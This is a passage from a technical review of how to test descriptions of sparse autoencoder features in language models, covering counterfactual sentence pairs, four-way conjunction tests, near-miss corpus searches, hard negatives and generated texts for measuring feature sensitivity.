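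The researchers used the evaluation to compare SAE designs, most of them with about 260,000 features, on a medium-sized model. They first checked which candidate metrics improved along with the SAE's training loss, because they had reason to expect lower loss to mean better features. The newer designs beat the standard SAE, but the researchers did not think the metrics could distinguish the newer designs from one another. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

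The design excludes every pair on which the feature does not differ. If a deadline feature stays off on both "Applications close at midnight" and "Applications open at midnight", the judge never sees the pair, although it contains a miss. A pair that leaves the feature on in both sentences is also excluded, even if the second activation is a false alarm. A feature could score well on its few remaining pairs while missing most instances of its concept. The score measures accuracy only among pairs where the feature flips, so it cannot be converted into sensitivity or specificity. Calculating those ratios requires keeping all four outcomes.

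The judge also works directly from activating examples, not from a written description of them. A good score shows that the examples contain enough information to predict the flips, but a short description of them might lose that information.

### LinguaLens and its counterfactual sentences

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built pairs for 145 properties of language, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The properties cover word forms, sentence structure, meaning and the use of language in context, with examples such as the past tense, the passive voice, similes and politeness. Each property has 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterfactual sentences, which are copies edited to remove it.

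Under the guidelines, each pair should differ by the smallest change that removes the property completely while keeping the sentence grammatical and its meaning as close as possible. For each property, people first wrote five pairs, then a language model expanded the set to 50, and people edited the results. Finally, volunteers who had worked on the Chinese sentences reviewed the English ones, and vice versa. In one successful pair, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which removes the linking verb "was" without changing the fact stated.

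Jing and colleagues ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE on each of its 32 layers, and searched for features that respond to each property. A feature counts as on in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold, which they define as its median activation on the corpus. Two ratios then describe how it behaves across the pairs:

- The *probability of sufficiency* covers the pairs in which the feature is off without the property. It is the share of them in which the feature is on when the property is present.
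- The *probability of necessity* covers the pairs in which the feature is on with the property. It is the share of them in which the feature is off once the edit removes the property.

These correspond to the two directions of editing, although each pair can serve both. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two ratios, so it is low if either ratio is low.

Suppose that a feature has these invented results on 50 pairs:

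| With the property | Without it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 36 |
| On | On | 6 |
| Off | Off | 7 |
| Off | On | 1 |

Sufficiency is 36 / (36 + 7), or 0.84, and necessity is 36 / (36 + 6), or 0.86. Their harmonic mean is 0.85. The reversed pair in the last row, where the feature responds in the wrong direction, affects neither ratio, so the harmonic mean can rise even when the feature fits the property less well. For example, if five of the seven off-off pairs became reversed pairs, sufficiency would rise to 36 / 38 and the harmonic mean to 0.90. The number of reversed pairs is therefore worth reporting separately.

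Jing and colleagues first kept the quarter of features with the largest average difference between the two versions, in either direction. They ranked these by score and gave the top ten to GPT-4o, which checked whether each feature's activations matched the property. Three linguists reviewed 290 of these judgments and agreed with 279.

Across representative layers, the selected features' average scores ranged from 0.64 for Chinese word forms to 0.86 for Chinese sentence structure. The English averages were between 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers chose the features for their high scores on these same pairs, so the averages are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new pairs.

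Another test used sentences that look similar to the target sentences but lack the property. A past-tense feature activated on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the sentences with the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness", which had 80 sentences each. A feature for contrast between clauses activated on 76 of 80 sentences with a contrast and on none that expressed sequence, cause, condition or a parallel. A feature for intransitive verbs, which take no object, activated on 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and on none of the sentences with four other kinds of verb.

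These are strong results for three features, but some closer controls are missing. A past-tense feature could be responding to the letters "-ed" rather than to tense. Sentences with "a wooded hill" would test this, as would past forms without the ending, such as "went".

### Conjunctions need four versions

Some features activate only when two elements appear together. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes one in CLIP, a model that processes images. The feature, labeled "Despair" in the paper, requires both spilled pills and a frowning face. It activates most strongly on a patch of background floor far from the pills, so the location of the peak is a poor guide to the cause. Han and colleagues instead traced the activation back through the network to the parts of the image that contributed to it.

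A tester who only removed the pills would see the feature switch off and might call it a pill feature. Removing only the face would suggest a frown feature. The direct test uses four images, with both elements, with only the pills, with only the face, and with neither. For any two elements A and B, the main patterns are:

| Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
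| On | Off | Off | Off | The feature needs both |
| On | On | On | Off | Either is enough |
| On | On | Off | Off | Only A matters |
| On | On | On | On | Neither matters here |
| Off | On | Off | Off | The feature needs A without B |

Removing one element at a time leaves the feature on both when either element is enough and when neither matters. Only the version with neither element distinguishes these cases, and it is easy to leave out.

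When activations vary in strength, the tester can calculate an interaction:

$$I = a_{\text{both}} - a_{A} - a_{B} + a_{\text{neither}}$$

If the feature's activation is 3 with both elements and 0 otherwise, $I$ is 3. If each element independently adds 1.5, the four activations are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and $I$ is 0. If either element alone is enough to produce the full activation of 3, $I$ is −3.

Two elements can show a positive interaction even if they don't interact before they reach the feature. Suppose that each adds 2 to the feature's weighted sum and the offset is −3. The sum is then 1 with both elements, −1 with one and −3 with neither. ReLU turns the negative sums into 0, so the feature is on only when both elements are present, even though their contributions add up independently. A tester who records the sums before ReLU can see each element's separate contribution.

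Conjunctions like "Despair" may be fairly common in some layers. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer of the vision model for ones whose activation peaked in a different place from its cause. These were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of those checked in layer 22. Many represent abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour", though not all are conjunctions.

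The number of versions doubles with each element, so three elements need eight versions. In a small, regular domain, you can still test every combination. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 in the form "calc: a+b=". They recorded feature activations at the equals sign and plotted each feature on a 100-by-100 grid. A diagonal line means the feature depends on the total, and a repeating grid pattern means it depends on the remainders of the two numbers, such as their last digits. Each plot shows exactly when the feature activates within this set of sums, so no boundary in the set is left untested.

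### Units that respond to something missing

The last row of the table above describes a unit that needs A present and B absent. An imaginary feature for unclosed brackets in code would be one example. It is off after "print(len(x))" and on after "print(len(x)", so deleting a character switches it on. Its activating examples all contain opening brackets, so a reader could easily describe it as "brackets".

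If a feature activates only when a closing bracket is missing, removing elements from activating texts cannot reveal this, because those texts have no closing bracket to remove. The tester has to add the bracket to an activating text and see whether the feature switches off, or delete it from a text that doesn't activate the feature and see whether the feature switches on.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if introducing the concept lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a positive input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent. In the bracket example, the opening bracket supplies the positive input and the closing bracket cancels it.

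The same arrangement can arise in training. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative connection from a channel that responds to green. The patches that activated this output most showed only the other colours. The researchers found the green pixel when they looked at the patches with the lowest activation.

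They then tested larger image classifiers. For each unit near the end of the network, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either a random one or the one that activated the unit least. Random patches served as the control edit, since they create similar artificial borders. These are the average activations for three networks:

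| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least activating patch lowers the average by 2.04 and a random patch lowers it by 0.30, so most of the drop comes from the content of the patch. In ViT-B/16, the drops are 0.10 and 0.04, so omitting the random-patch control would have overstated the effect considerably.

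Hesse and colleagues found that units often respond to both the presence of one class and the absence of a similar one. For instance, some units that matter for recognising Border Collies respond less when the image contains patterns typical of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers base this finding on examples, and all their experiments use images, so it is unclear how common such units are in language models.

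ReLU hides inhibition in a text where the feature is already off, because an activation of 0 cannot fall further. To detect inhibition, a tester should add the suspected element to texts with high activations, or record the sum before ReLU. The scoring method must also count effects in both directions. In LinguaLens, for example, a feature that switches on only when the property is absent would pass the initial filter, but its sufficiency score would be 0.

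### How an edit goes wrong

Many edits change more than intended. Turning "The cake is eaten by the boy" into "The boy eats the cake" removes the passive, but it also changes the word order, the length and the first noun. Some properties cannot be removed alone, so the best remedy is to remove the word or property in several ways, each with different side effects. If the deadline feature switches off whether "due" becomes "out", "ready" or "late", the loss of "due" is the most likely cause, because it is the only change the three edits share.

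Longer texts make the problem worse. For *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. They describe the stories in a pair as differing only in one targeted attribute, but they prompted the model for stories that diverge significantly in perspective, context or implication. They average each feature's activation over all the tokens in each story and take the difference between the two stories. The largest difference contributes to a score for the whole SAE.

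After tuning, this score ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order as an established benchmark that relies on a language model, so the method can be useful for comparing SAEs. It provides little evidence about any single feature, because two stories with different perspectives also differ in vocabulary, events and tone, and any of these could explain the difference in activation.

Edits can also shift token positions. Adding a word moves every later token, and so does replacing a word with one that splits into more tokens. A tester who compares the sixth token in both versions may then be comparing two different words. To avoid this, the tester can choose replacements with the same number of tokens, or compare the same word at its new position.

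The start of a text needs special care because language models often produce extremely large internal values at a few positions, largely regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan found 62 SAE features in a Llama model that were active almost exclusively at the marker that opens the text. If a tester includes this position when taking the maximum activation, an edit can seem to have no effect because the opening marker never changes. Leaving out the first position is a sensible default, but it doesn't always solve the problem. Doing so cut the share of activation variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

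Finally, an edit can produce text that nobody would write. Despite its guidelines and reviews, LinguaLens contains the pair "He was able to stabilize the situation" and "He was able to stable the situation". The edit was meant to remove a verb suffix, but it also made the sentence ungrammatical. Another edit only deletes "the" from "Have you seen the blue notebook anywhere?" A feature that responds to well-formed English could switch off in both cases and be mistaken for a detector of suffixes or of known objects.

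To catch this mistake, the tester needs a control edit that introduces a similar error elsewhere in the sentence, such as "He were able to stabilize the situation", because a grammatical control would not reveal it. If the feature also switches off there, it is probably reacting to the error. Where possible, a natural replacement is better. "He was able to calm the situation" removes the suffix but keeps the grammar and most of the meaning.

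## Finding near misses in a corpus

A tester can search a corpus for near misses, which are texts that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. Unlike edited sentences, these texts read naturally and can test differences that nobody thought of. Texts can resemble each other in several ways, and the kind of resemblance the tester chooses determines which errors the search can find.

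### What counts as close

The value of close texts is easiest to see when researchers chose the detector's concept themselves. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained 16 small add-ons to a language model, each meant to respond to one three-digit code, such as 864, and to no other. In 576 tests with random codes, no add-on responded, so these tests alone would have made the add-ons look perfect. In 576 tests with codes one digit away from the right one, the add-ons responded 26 times, even though their training had included codes like these as negative examples.

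Nobody knows a feature's concept in advance, so the tester should look for several kinds of closeness. These are invented silent texts for the deadline feature, again with a threshold of 1:

| Kind of closeness | Silent text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | "Applications close at midnight" | Whether the feature covers the whole concept |
| Same word, other sense | "The delay was due to Friday's storm" | Whether the word is enough |
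| Same topic, no concept | "The report runs to forty pages" | Whether the topic is enough |
| Similar feature active | "The library reopens on Friday" | Whether the description separates the two features |
| Activation just below the threshold | "The report arrived late on Friday" (0.8) | Whether the threshold matches a change in content |

A search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It can find texts that describe deadlines in words that none of the activating examples contain, so it is good for finding misses. It is less useful for features that respond to grammar or spelling. For a past-tense feature, it would mostly return texts on the same subjects as the activating examples, whatever their tense.

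To find other senses of a word that seems to matter, such as "due", the tester collects texts that contain the word but do not activate the neuron or feature. Sorting these texts from least to most similar to the activating examples should bring other senses to the top.

Unusual texts that contain the word and do activate the feature are also worth reading. De Schamphelaere and colleagues show a feature whose top corpus examples contain "perpetuate" in sentences about conflict and harmful stereotypes. The description based on these examples includes "negative conditions, stereotypes, or inequality". A model trained to write activating texts produced sentences about geological faults that perpetuate earthquakes, with activations of about 24 to 25, close to the corpus maximum of 26.9. The social themes apparently reflect how people use the word rather than what the feature requires.

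The simplest source of texts on the same topic is the document that contains the activating example. Its other sentences usually share the example's topic, author and style. Sentences before the activating one make better comparisons than those after it, because the model processes them before it reaches the concept.

Similar features are useful for finding near misses because many of them have the same description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 SAE features that researchers had described by hand and found that 101 of them were described as "plural nouns". According to their notes, some of these features activate in algebra, in scientific writing or mainly on the objects of prepositions. Text that activates one plural-noun feature but not another is a near miss for the second, and the description "plural nouns" cannot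 explain why the second is off.

The last kind of closeness is based on activation alone, so the texts may look nothing like the activating examples. For the many SAEs that set every activation below a threshold to zero, the tester has to record the value before that step. If the texts just below the threshold have the same content as those just above it, the threshold splits a gradual response. Lowering it slightly would then turn some misses into correct activations.

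### Retrieving the texts

To search by meaning, the tester first divides the corpus into windows of equal length and records the feature's maximum activation on each. The windows should come from different documents than the examples used to write the feature's description. Delisle and Tan, for instance, used separate sets of articles for writing descriptions and testing them. It also makes sense to set aside windows whose maximum activation is just below the threshold and study them separately, so that a small change in the threshold does not reclassify the near misses.

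The next step is to embed the activating and silent windows and find the silent ones most similar to the activating ones. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for EleutherAI's scoring library Delphi, describes a built-in option that does this by building an index with the similarity-search tool FAISS. The example settings use a small open embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

If $e(t)$ is the embedding of a silent text $t$, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the activating examples, a simple ranking score is

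$$s(t) = \max_i \cos\big(e(t), e(a_i)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Taking the maximum is safer than comparing $t$ with the average of the activating examples. If a feature responds to both deadlines and shop closures, the average lies between the two themes and may be close to neither.

The search itself takes little compute. Embeddings do not depend on the feature, so the tester can compute them once and reuse them for every feature in the model. Comparing 40 activating examples with a million windows that do not activate the feature then takes 40 million cosine similarities, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds.

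Corpora often repeat the same notices and articles, so the tester should keep only one silent text from each group of near-duplicates. This prevents ten copies of one press release from counting as ten misses. But the tester should keep a silent text that nearly duplicates an *activating* one, because the two form a natural minimal pair. If their windows are identical, the difference in activation must come from the text before them, so the tester should read further back.

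A tester who gives a judge both near misses and activating texts has to prepare the two groups in the same way. Chen found a failure to do this in the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Fuzzing is a variant of detection in which the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit the description. The activating texts are 17-token windows, and in 91.3% of them the activation peaks at the middle token, which is therefore marked. In the non-activating windows, the middle token is almost never marked.

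Chen tested a rule that outputs "fits" whenever the middle token has a mark, regardless of the text or the description. On 1,001 stored runs covering 500 GPT-2 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the non-activating windows were placed at random, the rule would still score 0.880.

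Chen also proves a limit on such rules. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating texts. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of mark patterns. No rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big).$$

If the two distributions are the same, $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 and the rule does no better than chance. A tester can make them the same by choosing marks in the same way for both groups, or by leaving the marks out. Cutting all windows at random positions removes the related clue that activating windows have their peak in the middle. Chen built such windows, and their activations matched the published ones only when each window began with the model's opening marker.

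Finally, somebody has to read the texts and decide whether each fits the description. The reader should see near misses mixed with activating texts and not know which are which, because someone who knows that the feature is off may be tempted to find a reason why a text does not really fit.

### What follows from a near miss

A near miss that fits the description is a counterexample to the claim that the feature activates on everything the description covers. The next step is to look for a pattern in these counterexamples. Suppose the 20 closest texts that don't activate the deadline feature include eight deadlines, seven of which give a clock time and do not contain "due". The description is then too broad, and a narrower one would require either "due" or a named day.

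To estimate a feature's sensitivity, the tester has to sample texts that fit the description without regard to whether they activate the feature. The number of misses among the closest non-activating texts is not an error rate, because a search in a large enough corpus will find misses for almost any imperfect feature. For example, a corpus might contain 100,000 texts about deadlines, and a deadline feature might activate on 99% of them. The remaining 1,000 are misses, and they could easily fill the top 20 search results, because the non-activating texts most similar to the activating ones tend to fit the description too.

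If a feature does not activate on a near miss, this supports the description's boundary, but only against other descriptions that would have included the text. The feature does not activate on "The delay was due to Friday's storm", which contains both "due" and a weekday. This rules out the hypothesis that these two words are enough, and supports the idea that the feature requires somebody to have something to do. The lack of activation on "The report runs to forty pages" only rules out the hypothesis that any mention of a report is enough, which few people would have believed.

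Some texts will be hard to classify. For example, a sentence saying that a train leaves on Friday gives a deadline to anyone who wants to catch it. The tester should record these texts separately. If the feature is off on most of them, a clearer description can exclude them explicitly.

### How close negatives change the scores

Ma and colleagues test descriptions of SAE features using negative sentences that are similar to the ones that activate the feature, and they report that these refute descriptions more effectively. Their method also exposed biases in existing ways of interpreting features. McCann describes the weakness they identified as a recall bias, meaning that ordinary detection tends to let overly broad descriptions score well.

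For example, suppose that a feature activates only on legal deadlines but is described as "deadlines". A judge using this description will accept all the activating texts. If none of 50 random negatives mentions a deadline, the judge will reject them all, and balanced accuracy will be 1. If 30 of 50 close negatives mention tax or homework deadlines, the judge will wrongly accept those 30, and balanced accuracy for the same feature and description will fall to 0.70.

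Delisle and Tan compared random texts with texts from similar features, meaning features with close decoder directions. AUROC was lower on the similar texts, by 0.08 to 0.16 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and by 0.04 to 0.10 when Mistral wrote them. The drop was smallest for GPT-2 and largest for Gemma-2-9B, whichever model wrote the descriptions.

Delisle and Tan also tested the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal damaged the model's predictions most. With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.47 on random negatives and 0.41 on similar ones. Both scores are below 0.5, so the judge tended to rank inactive texts above activating ones. Mistral's descriptions of the same features scored 0.67 and 0.63, so the descriptions or the judge, rather than the features, caused much of the failure.

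McCann proposes a more direct comparison between similar features, but does not test it on a language-model judge. For each target feature, the tester finds the eight other features whose activating texts overlap most with its own. For each of these neighbours, the tester draws four pairs of texts, each with one text that activates only the target and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge, using the target's description, rates the first text as more likely to activate the target. If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the score will be about 0.5, even if the phrase predicts both features well on ordinary text.

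McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much work as a single detection score. But the 32 pairs require 64 judgments, slightly fewer than the 70 texts in EleutherAI's detection test, so the extra work may be modest in practice, apart from finding the neighbours.

### Near misses defined by activation

De Schamphelaere and colleagues included near misses when they tested whether generated texts are as useful as corpus texts for writing descriptions of 512 SAE features from Qwen3.6-27B. For each feature, the test set had 20 activating windows of 64 tokens, spread where possible over four equal bands of activation strength. It also had ten windows with zero activation and ten near misses, whose highest activation was below the SAE's threshold of about 1.6. All the windows came from a scan of 16 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 both wrote the descriptions and judged the windows.

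| Source of the description | Activating windows accepted | Other windows rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus texts | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% | 0.68 |
| A different feature (control) | 7% | 94% | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that the negatives were easy for every method and that the differences in score came from the activating windows. Their rejection rates combine the two kinds of negatives, but each kind makes up half the total, so we can calculate a minimum rejection rate for the near misses. Even if the judge rejected every window with zero activation, it must have rejected about 82% of the near misses to reach 91% overall. For descriptions based on generated texts, the same calculation gives about 97%.

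One likely reason is that this definition of a near miss does not require similar content. A window with an activation of 0.1 qualifies, even though it is far below the threshold and may have no topic or words in common with the activating texts. A search for texts with similar meanings would probably have found harder negatives.

The results also suggest that, if the descriptions based on corpus texts are roughly right, the concept fades gradually as activation falls rather than ending abruptly at the threshold. With these descriptions, the judge accepted 71% of activating windows overall, but only 37% of those in the weakest band. Below the threshold, it accepted at most 18% of the near misses.

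### Hard negatives in AxBench

Close negatives can also come from a language model instead of a corpus. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering the model with them. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model uses a written description to generate instructions, positive responses that express the concept, and negative responses that do not.

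*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes the benchmark's hard negatives as responses on a related topic that specifically avoid the concept. For a feature that is supposed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, a response about San Francisco's ferries would be a suitable test.

*Retrieval is Enough* used ten of these concepts to compare three methods on Gemma-2-9B. HARP, the method it proposes, is an agent that uses tools and needs no training. The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Each concept had 36 positives, 36 random negatives and between two and eight hard negatives. The score is again the AUROC:

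| Method | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE | 0.704 | 0.693 |

Only 48 of the 408 negatives were hard, so the first column mostly reflects random ones. HARP and the oracle score almost the same there, but HARP leads by 0.10 with hard negatives. *Retrieval is Enough* suggests that the oracle relies partly on surface cues, which the hard negatives are meant to remove. The SAE's score barely changes, but it was already much worse than the others with random negatives, so this does not mean that it draws the boundary well. The second column is a rough estimate because there were fewer than five hard negatives per concept on average.

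### Why random negatives remain common

Many tests still use random texts as negatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using a detection test that compares top-activating texts with random ones. Some newer tests also use negatives that are too easy to reveal much about a boundary. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures specificity by subtracting a feature's average activation on low-activating samples from its average on maximally activating ones, and treats a large gap as evidence of a clear boundary.

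In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the averages on strongly activating samples ranged from 17.8 to 28.7 across five methods of writing descriptions. On low-activating samples, they ranged only from 0.5 to 0.7, so subtracting them doesn't change the ranking of the methods. The gap between the two averages therefore mostly measures how strongly a description's best samples activate the feature, and shows little about where the feature stops responding.

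Random negatives are still worth using because they take less work. Most features are off on most texts, so a tester can use one random sample for almost every feature. Near misses require a separate search for each feature, and reading them takes much longer than finding them. At half a minute per text, checking 20 near misses for each of 1,000 features would take about 167 hours.

Random negatives also make SAEs easier to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the sample of activating texts, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design. For detection on the model Apertus-8B, the corpus alone accounted for 50% of the variation and the SAE's design for 11%. A near-miss search adds more choices, including the embedding model and the number of candidates to read, so results from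 different groups would be even harder to compare.

Another problem with negatives based on similar features is that they depend on the SAE under test. A larger SAE may divide the same concept among more features, giving each one closer neighbours. Its feature descriptions could then score worse only because their negatives are harder.

However, the argument from comparability applies better to averages than to individual features. On Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Stable differences between features accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores, so a feature that scored well on one corpus often scored poorly on another. Some of this instability may occur because a feature responds to content that is common in one corpus and rare in another, but scores were unstable even between two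 collections of general web text.

A fixed random sample is a reasonable choice for comparing whole SAEs, but near misses are more useful for checking the descriptions that a particular conclusion depends on. If a study relies on ten features, reading 20 near misses for each takes less than two hours.

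## Generating texts that should activate the feature and do not

In July 2024, Anthropic used texts from a corpus to measure the sensitivity of features it had earlier presented from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of four concepts, and each concept had a corresponding feature. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare in the corpus to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly stayed off, even on highly relevant snippets. For instance, the brain-science feature did not activate on a passage about how axons grow in the central nervous system.

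A language model can write texts about rare concepts as easily as common ones. But someone has to tell it what to write about, and if the instruction is wrong, even a reliable feature may stay off.

### Texts written from a poor description

*FADE* describes an SAE feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will probably mention leather and trousers, so the feature will stay off even if it activates on every use of the idiom.

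*FADE* measures this problem with a score called clarity, which compares a feature's activations on texts generated from its description with its activations on random corpus texts. Clarity is 1 if the two groups separate perfectly and 0 if neither tends to have higher activations. Some SAE features had low clarity even though their descriptions did fairly well when *FADE* checked them against corpus texts. These descriptions were close to the right concept but too imprecise for generating texts that activate the feature.

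For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, average clarity was 0.57 with about 16,000 features and 0.46 with about 65,000. *FADE* suggests that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes their features harder to describe. The features in the larger SAE could also be less reliable. Clarity depends on both the description and the feature, so clarity scores can't separate the two explanations.

The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL neurons also generated its texts from descriptions. This is a fair way to test a neuron's description because the neuron is part of the model. An SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in the model, so the feature itself may be faulty.

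### Ten new texts from fifteen examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the description out. Their method has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for 15 activating examples of the feature. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five are a random sample that favors stronger activations. Keep only the activating token and the ten tokens on each side.
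2. Give the examples to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, with the activating tokens marked. The prompt tells it to preserve whatever all the examples share and to vary only what varies among them.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the original model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share of the ten that activate the feature. This is its sensitivity.

One feature activates on the word "resource" in code and in questions about software. GPT-4.1-mini's new texts included a question about the resource directory of a Python web application. A model given only the description "the word 'resource'" might have written about water or oil. In preliminary tests, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

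They say the method measures sensitivity "as if we had a perfect explanation", meaning one precise enough to produce texts indistinguishable from the examples, but no broader. This assumes that 15 examples show what the feature responds to, and that GPT-4.1-mini keeps the relevant pattern in the new texts. The new texts must also be more than copies. A new text and an example shared at least five tokens in a row leading up to the activation in 3.1% of comparisons, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

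Even a perfect explanation of the examples may be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Suppose the 15 examples for a "harmful requests" feature all ask about weapons. GPT-4.1-mini will write more requests about weapons, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 even if it never activates on requests about fraud. A high score shows that the feature activates consistently on texts like its examples. To test whether it covers harmful requests in general, the tester needs texts chosen by concept, as in Anthropic's corpus test.

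Using both kinds of generated text helps to locate the fault:

| Texts from the description | Texts from the examples | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | Activate | No fault found |
| Stay off | Activate | The description is wrong or too broad |
| Stay off | Stay off | The feature is unreliable, or its examples hide a pattern |
| Activate | Stay off | The examples are misleading or too short |

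### Interpretable features with low sensitivity

Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. The SAE has about a million features and was trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 were left after filtering. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, some of these scores may be too low by chance. If the texts are independent, a feature that activates on 80% of suitable texts has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under 1 in 10,000, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the lowest scores.

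Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. This makes sense because misses rarely lower the interpretability score. Tian and colleagues used the detection score from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues' *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs. The score is based on 14 texts, of which ten are random, two have top activations, and two come from a sample weighted by activation. Misses seldom turn up among so few random texts.

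The two scores also disagreed in the other direction, with some features scoring high on sensitivity but low on interpretability. When the researchers inspected some of these features, most looked interpretable, and they attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automatic scoring.

Wider SAEs, which have more features, had lower sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, SAEs with about 65,000 features had average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94, while those with a million had averages of 0.85 to 0.87. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features activate, and they also found it in smaller SAEs of seven designs. Worse descriptions cannot explain the decline, because the method does not use descriptions. But more specific features could be harder for GPT-4.1-mini to understand from 15 examples, which would lower their scores even if the features activated reliably.

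### Do the failed texts really resemble the examples?

A low score could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. The texts were of three kinds:

| Text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
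| Real activating text | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable", 96% at least "closely related" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed texts therefore looked almost as similar to the examples as real activating texts did. The comparison is imprecise because, with 24 real texts, the true share could plausibly be between about 64% and 93%. One of the paper's three authors also helped rate the texts, though the blinding should limit any bias.

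A bigger concern is that human raters may miss the pattern that the feature tracks. They judge mainly by what a text is about, while a feature may depend on how words split into tokens or on what comes before them. If GPT-4.1-mini misses the pattern too, the new texts may lack it and still look right to the raters.

The study contains a likely case of this. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, whereas the real examples came from longer passages. Features failed more often on texts with a short lead-in, although they still activated on most of them. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of exactly 0, and Tian and colleagues think the lack of a lead-in may be the cause for three of them. A rater could easily call a text with a short lead-in "indistinguishable", because its content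 is right.

### The features left out

Tian and colleagues dropped any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features. They also required at least 90% of a feature's shortened examples to activate it. If a feature responds to a word 30 tokens earlier, shortening the example removes that word, and new texts modelled on the short version will probably fail to activate the feature too.

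The length requirement excluded 51% of the features tested in Gemma Scope's 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in its million-feature SAEs, so the comparison between widths covers only the remaining 49% and 21%. The decline persisted when the researchers used cutoffs other than 90%.

In 112 smaller SAEs, the requirement excluded 36% of features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, which implies an average of roughly 0.55 for the excluded features. Some of these may be unreliable, but others may work well when they have enough context. Testing them on longer examples would help to separate the two groups. Until someone does, the published averages apply mainly to fairly common features that depend on nearby words.

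### Feature absorption

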